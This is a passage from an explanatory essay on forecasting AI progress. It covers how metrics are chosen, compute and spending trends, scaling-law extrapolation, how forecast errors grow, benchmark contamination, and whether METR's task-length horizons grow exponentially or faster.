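These replies prevent a forecaster from getting a different answer by renaming the same set of curves. But straight lines in D and straight lines in G are different sets of curves, and choosing between them requires something else.

Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data helps only a little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, switching programming languages changes that length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly emphasizes how fast the length of a hypothesis grows as the learning problem gets larger. The constant matters little for a very large data set, but many AI trends have only a few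 dozen points, so the constant could easily outweigh the difference in length between two hypotheses.

Bayesian statisticians can give the odd hypothesis a low prior probability. Suppose a forecaster initially considers steady growth in D a hundred times more probable than steady growth in G. Every measurement before T has the same probability under both hypotheses, so these measurements leave the odds at 100 to 1. The preference for D has to come from knowledge outside the series.

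Scorzato proposes looking for that knowledge in measurement. A rewritten theory counts as equivalent only if people can still measure its basic quantities directly, with an ordinary central value and margin of error. Ξ usually fails this test, but G may pass it, since a tester only has to run the benchmark and note the date. A one-month uncertainty in the date makes G uncertain by a sixth of a doubling.

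*On the role of simplicity in science* accepts that grue is measurable, but argues that such examples are weak because they have few consequences compared with real scientific theories. This suggests a practical objection to G. If D rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, then G does so only after a correction for the date. Even if G makes one chart look simpler, the same correction would have to go into every equation that connects the capability with loss, benchmark scores or cost.

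### Three questions about a metric

According to Scorzato, no solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance in 70 years. Forecasters can still use the debate to recognise metrics like G, by asking these questions:

- Can someone calculate the value without knowing the date or how other systems rank?
- Does one rule hold throughout, for every date, system and value?
- Is there a reason for the rule apart from its fit to this trend?

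A date in a metric's definition is harmless if changing it only moves the zero point or changes the unit. Counting release dates from 2019 instead of 2023 doesn't change a fitted slope. Changing the reference year for effective compute doesn't either, as long as it multiplies every value by the same factor.

Dates and ranks aren't the only way to hide a switch, though. Let K equal the base-10 logarithm of training compute up to 10³⁰ FLOP, and let each tenfold increase beyond that count as three:

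K = 30 + 3(log₁₀ C − 30) when C is above 10³⁰

Calculating K requires neither a date nor a rank. If no training run in the data has reached 10³⁰ FLOP, K and log compute fit those data equally well. But if a capability score has risen by one unit per unit of K, extending that trend predicts a rise of three units for every tenfold increase in compute beyond the threshold. K fails the other two questions because its rule changes at 10³⁰ FLOP and nothing about that number explains the change.

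K can also act like a date-dependent metric. If the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and compute grows fourfold a year, the switch comes in about five years.

| Metric | Needs no date or rank | One rule throughout | Reason apart from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log compute | Yes | Yes | Power laws from separate training experiments |
| Logit of a score | Yes | Yes | Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100% |
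| K, with a switch at 10³⁰ FLOP | Yes | No | None |
| W, with a smooth term in the date | No | Yes | None |
| G, with a switch at T | No | No | None |

The question about one rule is the easiest to evade, because K can also be written as a single formula, log₁₀ C + 2 × max(0, log₁₀ C − 30). Whether a formula seems to switch depends on which functions people accept as basic, much as whether the definition of "green" mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Judging a metric therefore has to depend mostly on the question about reasons.

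Some rules contain special values for good reasons. For instance, the lower limit of 25% in a logit for four-option questions comes from random guessing, so it would be right whatever the trend looked like.

Log compute passes easily. The base-10 logarithm of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 25.3, regardless of when someone calculates it or how many larger models have appeared since. But an acceptable metric can still give a bad forecast. Raw scores and logits both pass, yet in the earlier example, extrapolating them gave dates for a 99% score that were more than two years apart. The questions exclude only contrived metrics, so choosing among ordinary ones requires evidence about errors, ceilings and causes.

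### Ranks and re-estimated indices

Some rewards depend only on who comes first. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. Their theorems about whether a leader's advantage lasts do not cover such rewards, because these depend on several developers' capabilities at once and can jump when one developer overtakes another. The leader may keep winning contracts even as its advantage in accuracy shrinks towards zero.

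Fogelson and colleagues add that chance can weaken this result. In the earlier example of a fast-spending leader and a developer with a fixed budget, the leader's accuracy after 20 years was 99.96% and the other developer's was 98.9%. If the two compete on a single question and a coin toss settles ties, the leader wins 50.5% of the time. On a test of 500 questions, it wins more than 99% of the time. The reward can thus be split almost equally or go almost entirely to the leader, depending on the length of the contest. They suggest using win rates or Elo ratings to model the expected reward.

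Ranks are a poor measure of progress. The best model ranks first every year, so its rank shows no progress, and an older model falls down the ranking without changing. A developer does need to forecast ranks, though, if it wants to know its chances of winning a contract.

Many AI trends include only models that set a record on release. Rank determines which models are included but not their values, so GPT-4's compute stayed the same after larger models appeared. The selection can still affect the trend's slope, as it did for the estimated growth of training compute.

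An index such as the ECI is less clear-cut, because it estimates all the models' capabilities in one statistical fit, so adding a new model can change the scores of old ones. In the earlier two-benchmark example, model X connected model A on the old benchmark to model B on the new one, and B came out 3 units above A. Suppose a new model, Y, scores 88% on the old benchmark, the same as X, but 38% on the new one, where X scored 27%. Y alone would put B about 2.5 units above A. A least-squares fit to the logits of all the scores puts B about 2.75 units above A, so the gap shrinks even though neither model has been retested.

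The same rule still applies to every model and date, and only the evidence has changed. If the statistical model is right, such revisions should become smaller as scores accumulate. Forecasters can avoid most problems by taking all the values in a trend from one edition of the index, because mixing editions could create a bend that comes only from the revision.

### Time before the present

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life to modern computing. The horizontal axis shows how long before the present each milestone occurred, so its values depend on the date of the chart. The vertical axis shows how long the next milestone took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall roughly along a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence of accelerating progress.

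Steady progress can produce the same picture. Suppose one milestone occurs every year, and a historian who pays more attention to recent events lists the milestones from 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. The time from each listed milestone to the next is half its age, so the points form a straight line. Redrawing the chart from the same list ten years later changes the ages but not the gaps.

| Years to the next listed milestone | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
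|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age when the historian draws the chart | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Age ten years later | 74 | 42 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

The new points form a curve. Halving the gap from 32 years to 16 now goes with a 43% fall in age, while halving it from 2 years to 1 goes with only a 14% fall. On a calendar axis, changing the starting year would have moved all the points by the same distance.

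The redrawing problem is small for most of Kurzweil's milestones, because ten years barely changes the age of an event that happened thousands or billions of years ago. The selection problem applies to all of them. Kurzweil combined lists from many sources to reduce it, but those sources may all favour recent events.

This axis also cannot show future dates. In the historian's example, extending the line puts further milestones half a year ago, a quarter of a year ago and so on, with infinitely many before today. If the chart were drawn in another year, the milestones would converge on that year instead. A forecaster can avoid this by replacing "the present" with a fixed date estimated from the data. The result is a hyperbolic trend, an ordinary hypothesis that later measurements can contradict.

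### Breaks in a trend

A forecaster may expect growth in D to slow from 3 a year to 1 at time T, perhaps because a supply of chips will run out. This forecast gives exactly the same predictions as the straight line in G. But a break in D shows readers the date and the new growth rate, so they can ask for the reason, whereas a straight line in G makes the slowdown look like a continuation of the past.

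The acceleration that Epoch AI reported in the ECI from April 2024 is an open break. An ECI point is defined the same way before and after it, and only the claimed slope changes. Researchers can test this claim because they have data from both sides of the break. For a predicted future break, there are no later data yet, so the case for it depends entirely on what would cause it.

Breaks in a trend also change which results count as surprising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology, examined land speed records. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through the whole history. When the study divided the same speeds into several straight trends, four records were ahead by 12 to 25 years.

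### How AI Impacts chose its metrics

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how often other technologies had made sudden leaps to help judge whether AI might make one. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Measuring in years makes the result independent of the units on the vertical axis, but the result still depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend.

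Anyone could produce a jump by inventing a metric. If D normally rises by 3 a year, adding 30 to it from some past date onwards creates a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore excludes "obscure metrics constructed to contain a discontinuity". Its example is weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one researcher's street, around the time her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. The only reason to choose that store, street and period is that they produce a jump.

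The group also excluded metrics that hardly anyone would care about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close variants of metrics already known to jump. This left many legitimate choices. For cotton gins, which remove seeds from cotton, the candidates included the amount of cotton each worker cleaned per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries. The choice often depended on which data the researchers could find.

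They deliberately looked for likely jumps, so their results are weak evidence of how common jumps are in general. Of the 38 trends they investigated, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. They treat these figures as roughly an upper bound for similar trends.

The choice of metric affected the findings even among metrics with an obvious purpose. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in the energy released per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. They brought no clear jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence on that was weak. The next table shows how results varied with the type of metric.

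| Type of metric | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Approximate measure of a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 33% | 0% |

Jumps were rarer in metrics closer to what people wanted from the technology. This pattern would be useful when choosing AI metrics, but six trends are too few to establish it, especially in a sample the researchers had selected for jumps.

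The assumed shape of the earlier trend also mattered. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential growth, leaned towards exponential in unclear cases, and started a new trend only after two unusually fast steps in a row. Under these assumptions, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876, and their displacement made six. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve on which neither measure jumped by more than ten years. Assuming hyperbolic growth also reduced the jump made by the SS *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large civilian ship, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

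For AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012, the researchers tried three ordinary metrics: the share of images it labelled wrongly, the logarithm of that share and its inverse. None showed a jump of more than ten years. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the scale, although the earlier trend rested on only two years of competition data.

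## The regularities an extrapolation relies on and how they have been tested

Even with a sensible metric and a good fit, a forecaster has to assume that certain past regularities will continue. Extrapolating a line that predicts a capability score from the date requires five such assumptions, and a different observation would refute each one.

| Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
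| Inputs keep growing at the fitted rate | Compute or spending grows at a clearly different rate for longer than its usual ups and downs |
| The relation between inputs and the metric keeps its form | Models of known compute miss the fitted curve on the same side, by more as compute rises |
| Deviations from the trend behave as they did | Forecasts miss by more, or stay wrong for longer, than the past scatter implied |
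| The metric keeps measuring the same thing | Models gain on the benchmark but not on new questions of the same kind |
| The forecast reaches no bound | The line needs more of something than exists, or progress levels off near a limit |

Someone who predicts the score of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, without giving a date, does not need the assumption about inputs.

Two assumptions can also fail in ways that cancel out. If compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds one point to a score, the score rises by one point a year. If compute growth then slows to tenfold every two years, but better algorithms double the gain from each tenfold increase, the score still rises by one point a year. A linear trend over time is therefore weak evidence that either assumption held.

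### How fast compute and spending are growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Other measures of the same build-up have grown more slowly. The table adds two estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
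| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | Recent years |
| All the compute OpenAI uses | about 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| The world's stock of AI compute | about 3 times | 2025 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Since 2023 |

Chip sales are the clearest sign of a slowdown, because they grew about sixfold in 2023 but more recently 2.5-fold a year. The stock of chips is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing at the recent rate, growth in the stock must eventually fall towards that rate. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while, but only if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

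The fivefold figure for training could also be out of date. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so a recent change in their growth might not show yet.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown for two reasons. Larger projects take longer to go from plan to product, and investors unsure of their returns will want to see revenue from one step before paying for the next. OpenAI's spending showed no sign of a slowdown by May 2026. Its president had testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 spending.

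### What slower compute growth would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon is then

γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

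where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. These are logarithmic growth rates, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute spent on experiments, the model says that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

with β and λ positive. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, everything in the bracket is proportional to the growth of compute. With a constant γ, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

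A constant γ means the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share their algorithms. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variance within families, and for 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and data. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard two families as decisive.

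They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone due one year after that date is delayed by one year, and a milestone due five years after it is delayed by five.

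The forecast is sensitive to the shape of the power law. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline with compute, as the flattening suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as an input to algorithmic progress had a much smaller effect. With that input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption that algorithms depend on compute matters more. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. If that continued regardless of compute, a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would cut the growth rate of the horizon by only 26%. Their model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up algorithms research so much that progress accelerates sharply without more compute.

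Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up without faster compute growth. Globaia reports a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and late 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping researchers, though that share is a guess. If the estimate is right, forecasters can no longer predict Anthropic's progress from compute alone.

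### Calendar time against investment

The history of computer chips suggests that forecasting from inputs may not improve on extrapolating over time. In an informal comparison of semiconductor data up to 2010, progress was slightly closer to a straight line when plotted against calendar years than against cumulative investment, and much closer than when plotted against the industry's yearly revenue and investment. Someone who tried in 1990 to improve on Moore's law by predicting investment might have made the forecast worse.

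One possible explanation is that some work has to happen in sequence, however much money is available. Better chips also help engineers design the next ones, while the remaining problems get harder, and these effects may roughly cancel. But nobody in this argument denies that progress would stop if investment did, so a moderate fall in investment should slow it.

A comparison of fits to one industry cannot settle this. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a much better test on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They used hindcasts, in which the researcher fits a method to early data and scores it on later data already known. The main contest was between two laws:

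- Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls exponentially with time.
- Wright's law says that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, because producers learn by making things.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Nagy and colleagues found. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), eliminating t makes cost proportional to cumulative production to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. By the same algebra, dates and log compute are interchangeable while compute grows exponentially at a constant rate.

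The test also favoured Wright's law because it used actual production figures. A real forecaster has to predict production as well, which adds error.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Moore's law and Wright's law again on 51 products and technologies and also found them about equally good. They showed that Wright's law can predict much better than Moore's only when the growth of production fluctuates a lot. When growth is steady, we can't tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. Whitfill and colleagues have the same problem, because OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both rose at nearly constant rates. Their case for compute rests on theory and the two model families.

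Lafond and colleagues recommend forecasting costs from time if business continues as usual, and from production for policy questions, provided that production causes costs to fall. That condition may not always hold. They cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even where patenting, a measure of inventive effort, did not grow exponentially. For AI, extrapolating a trend over time is a reasonable default for a year or two ahead, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a chip shortage or a funding cut.

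### When the best fit is not the best forecast

The second assumption in the table is about the shape of the curve, and a close fit to past data is poor evidence for it. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image model on increasing numbers of pictures and fitted a power law plus a floor to its error rate, using results from up to 500 million pictures. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided over that range. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the error rate at one to two billion pictures.

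Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 18 times as much data if the exponent is −0.24, but less than 6 times as much if it is −0.40.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their extrapolation error. They also proposed a new curve. If ε is the error rate after training on x examples, ε₀ the error rate from guessing and ε∞ the floor, then

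(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = β·x^c

With α = 0, the new curve is the ordinary power law with a floor. A positive α lets it start flat near the level of guessing, which an ordinary power law cannot do. In tests on image classification, translation and language tasks, the new curve generally extrapolated better than three older ones. These tests were mild because each curve was fitted to the lower half of the data range and used to predict the upper half, so no forecast went beyond twice the fitted scale.

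Neither curve can represent a metric that gets worse before it gets better. This happens in double descent, where the error of a growing model falls, rises for a while and then falls again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

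Here a is the limit of the metric y, and d is the scale at which the slope changes. On logarithmic axes, the slope of y − a is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The constant f controls how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another bracket with three more constants.

On a benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had published, the broken law extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Their own curve did best on 14% of the image tasks. On one image task, recognising bird species, the broken law's typical error was about 2%, compared with 3% for their curve and 9% for a simple power law.

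Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so only its forecasts count as evidence. Those forecasts are good, and some reach more than ten times the fitted scale. But the formula's flexibility doesn't help it predict a break that lies beyond the data. With c₁ = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the reducible part of y halfway to the break, at x = d/2, is only 0.2% below that of an unbroken law, which is too little to notice in ordinary noise. At ten times the break scale, it is half of what the unbroken law predicts.

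Later work has moved towards reporting this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) interprets the results for both curves as showing that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain, and it uses Bayesian inference instead of a single best-fitting curve. The equally good but conflicting fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found also support this conclusion. So does a further finding by Nagy and colleagues that a law combining time and cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

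### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

A forecaster who trusts the curve still needs to know how far reality may stray from it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year, y changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n_t. The shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the yearly noise. Each year's change starts from the previous year's value, so a shock shifts all later values of y, unlike scatter around a fixed line.

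To forecast τ years ahead, start from the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks arrive. The sum of τ independent shocks has variance τK².
- The estimated drift is off. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add, and the typical error is K√(τ + τ²/m). For a forecast three years ahead, based on six years of changes, this is K√(3 + 9/6) = K√4.5, or about 2.1 times the yearly noise K.

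The table compares this with scatter around a fixed line fitted by least squares to the same seven yearly values. Both rows assume the same variation in yearly changes and give the error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Scatter around a fixed line | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

AI trends probably contain both lasting and temporary deviations. A better training method stays available to later models, so its effect persists like a shock in a random walk, while a lucky test result doesn't affect later scores. An error band from an ordinary least-squares line is calculated as if every deviation were temporary, so it is too narrow if some last.

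Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk with thousands of hindcasts on 53 technologies, mostly using five year-to-year changes to predict up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The main reason was that shocks were correlated from one year to the next, so a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. After allowing for this correlation, the predicted errors agreed with the observed ones.

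The error factor of 2.1 in the example is therefore too low. It treats K as known, but six yearly changes also give only a rough estimate of K, and allowing for this raises the factor to 2.7. With the correlation between shocks that best matched the hindcasts, an approximate formula gives 3.4. For a metric whose yearly growth typically varies by half a doubling, the likely error after three years rises from a factor of 2.1 to about 3.3.

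Forecast errors fell as the window of historical data lengthened to 16 years, the longest in the main comparison, which suggests that the underlying rates of improvement were fairly stable. At long range, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, so AI progress would be harder to forecast if the pattern carries over.

This result may not carry over exactly to AI capability. The data are costs of products, and AI capability has no natural unit like a dollar per watt. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not improved significantly over their whole history, although a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones. Among the 62 technologies of Nagy and colleagues, the differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so which technology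 one is forecasting may matter more than which curve one picks.

### Whether the metric still measures the same thing

Even costs may not be comparable over time, because the product itself can change. Farmer and Lafond point out that a kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same product from one decade to the next, while television sets have improved enormously. A falling price per set therefore understates progress in televisions.

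The meaning of benchmark scores can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have found test material in training data, known as contamination, across widely used benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its problems from public software projects whose accepted fixes are also public, so models may have trained on the fixes.

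A model that can solve 60% of such problems unaided but has memorised the fixes for a fifth of them would score 68%, because it would get all of the memorised fifth right and 60% of the rest. If another tenth of the test leaked into the training data each year, the score would rise by four points a year with no gain in ability. New problems of the same kind would reveal this, because the model would still solve only 60% of them.

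Once people stop trusting a benchmark, developers have little reason to report scores on it, and a forecast about those scores may never resolve. The forecaster then has to switch to another benchmark and join the two series, which brings all the difficulties of a combined index.

Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and question sets that evaluators keep secret. New questions prevent memorisation but can change a benchmark's difficulty. If the questions get harder as fast as models improve, scores stay flat. Evaluators can check for this by running the same stored model on every edition, since any change in its score beyond random variation must come from the questions.

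### Limits inside the forecast range

Limits on a trend's inputs are easier to miss than a ceiling on the score itself. An analyst can find them by extending each input along with the trend and estimating when that input would run out.

Leading developers' share of the world's compute has such a limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's. It could keep quadrupling only if global spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. If that spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed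 up economic growth dramatically.

Training time is closer to its limit. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, so a slowdown is possible when runs reach the limit, but not certain.

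The supply of text is a less certain constraint. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that a sparse model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, may need about 240 training tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including poor text. With Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same run would need only about 115 trillion.

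Developers can train on the same text several times, and the post cites evidence that up to about five passes do little harm. Five passes over the entire archive would supply 1,200 trillion tokens, three times what the 2026 run needs. Because the optimal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, that would be enough for a run with nine times the compute, or about 16 months of growth at fivefold a year. The real margin is probably smaller, since much of an unfiltered archive is not worth training on.

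## Whether the task-length trend is exponential, faster or levelling off

METR's time horizons show how much such assumptions can matter within a single published series. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times for the series, each based on a different starting year. The table uses each one to extend Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes forward from the model's release in November 2025.

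| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | February 2027 |

All three rows assume exponential growth from the same starting point and differ only in the data window. That choice alone makes the highest one-year forecast 4.8 times the lowest. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 itself runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3.

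The doubling time shortens as the window moves later. Faster-than-exponential growth could produce this pattern, but so could a single jump to a higher growth rate around 2024. The doubling time would keep falling in the first case and stay at its new value in the second.

Some of the speed-up also comes from the change in tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimate of the trend since 2019 mixes results from both suites, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new one.

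Converting ability to minutes can also distort growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so the leading models moved through that range between those two releases. If ability improved steadily, a correctly converted horizon would have grown in a burst during that period and more slowly afterwards, and a forecaster could mistake the burst for an acceleration or its end for a plateau.

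*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) uses a sizable share of compute, much as in Epoch AI's scenario for reasoning models. If this argument is right, the 88.6-day trend is a poor basis for long extrapolations, however well it fits the existing data.

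### Three shapes that agree for six months

The next table compares three curves that start at 5.3 hours, the horizon of Opus 4.5, and grow similarly at first. The exponential doubles every 131 days. The faster curve also takes 131 days for its first doubling, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has the same underlying growth rate as the exponential and a ceiling of 40 hours.

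| | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 11.5 hours | 21 hours | 35 hours | 39 hours |
| Exponential | 14.0 hours | 37 hours | 254 hours | 1,750 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 14.3 hours | 46 hours | 1,130 hours | 780,000 hours |

After six months, the exponential and the faster curve differ by 2%, while METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction. After three years, the two curves differ by a factor of more than 400. The data will therefore distinguish between them only after their forecasts have begun to diverge widely.

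The faster curve does something that an exponential never does. If the first doubling takes T days, the time for all the doublings together is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T = 131, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029 (a finite-time singularity).

### The argument for an infinite horizon

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, give two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. First, each doubling should be easier than the last, because an AI that can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills that a two-month project requires, whereas going from one minute to two may require new ones. Second, an AI able to do any task would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point have been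 faster than exponential. They also gave some probability to ordinary exponential growth.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calls the infinite-horizon argument a good one, but the argument doesn't show when growth would speed up. Horizons could double at a constant rate for another decade and grow faster only at the end.

The argument also depends on what "horizon" means. METR fixes the success rate at 50%, so an infinite horizon would require an AI to succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length. If an AI makes an irreparable error in a small, constant fraction of steps, its horizon stays finite even if it makes far fewer errors than any person. Kwa adds that the meaning of very long horizons is unsettled, since a three-year horizon might mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can replace someone who works alone for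 three years. METR's suite has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a person, so its results can't show which meaning applies.

The length of a task also depends partly on how it is defined. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. If most year-long projects can be split up in this way, there may be few tasks that count as year-long on which to measure a horizon.

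Other definitions of the time horizon make a finite-time singularity more natural. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to the human level, instead of to a fixed rate. The post concludes that the data do not yet support a finite-time singularity very well for METR's measure, but support it better for this human-relative one.

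Suppose, as a simple model, that an AI is ahead of people by 1 unit of log-odds on one-minute tasks and loses 0.2 units of that lead each time task length doubles. People then catch up after five doublings, at 32 minutes. Now suppose that AI developers reduce the loss per doubling by 0.05 units each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lost per doubling | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
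| Human-relative horizon | 32 minutes | 102 minutes | 17 hours | 2 years | infinite |

The AI improves by the same amount every year, and the singularity comes from dividing by a number that reaches zero. The singularity marks the date on which AIs match people on tasks of every length. That would matter, but it does not require progress to speed up.

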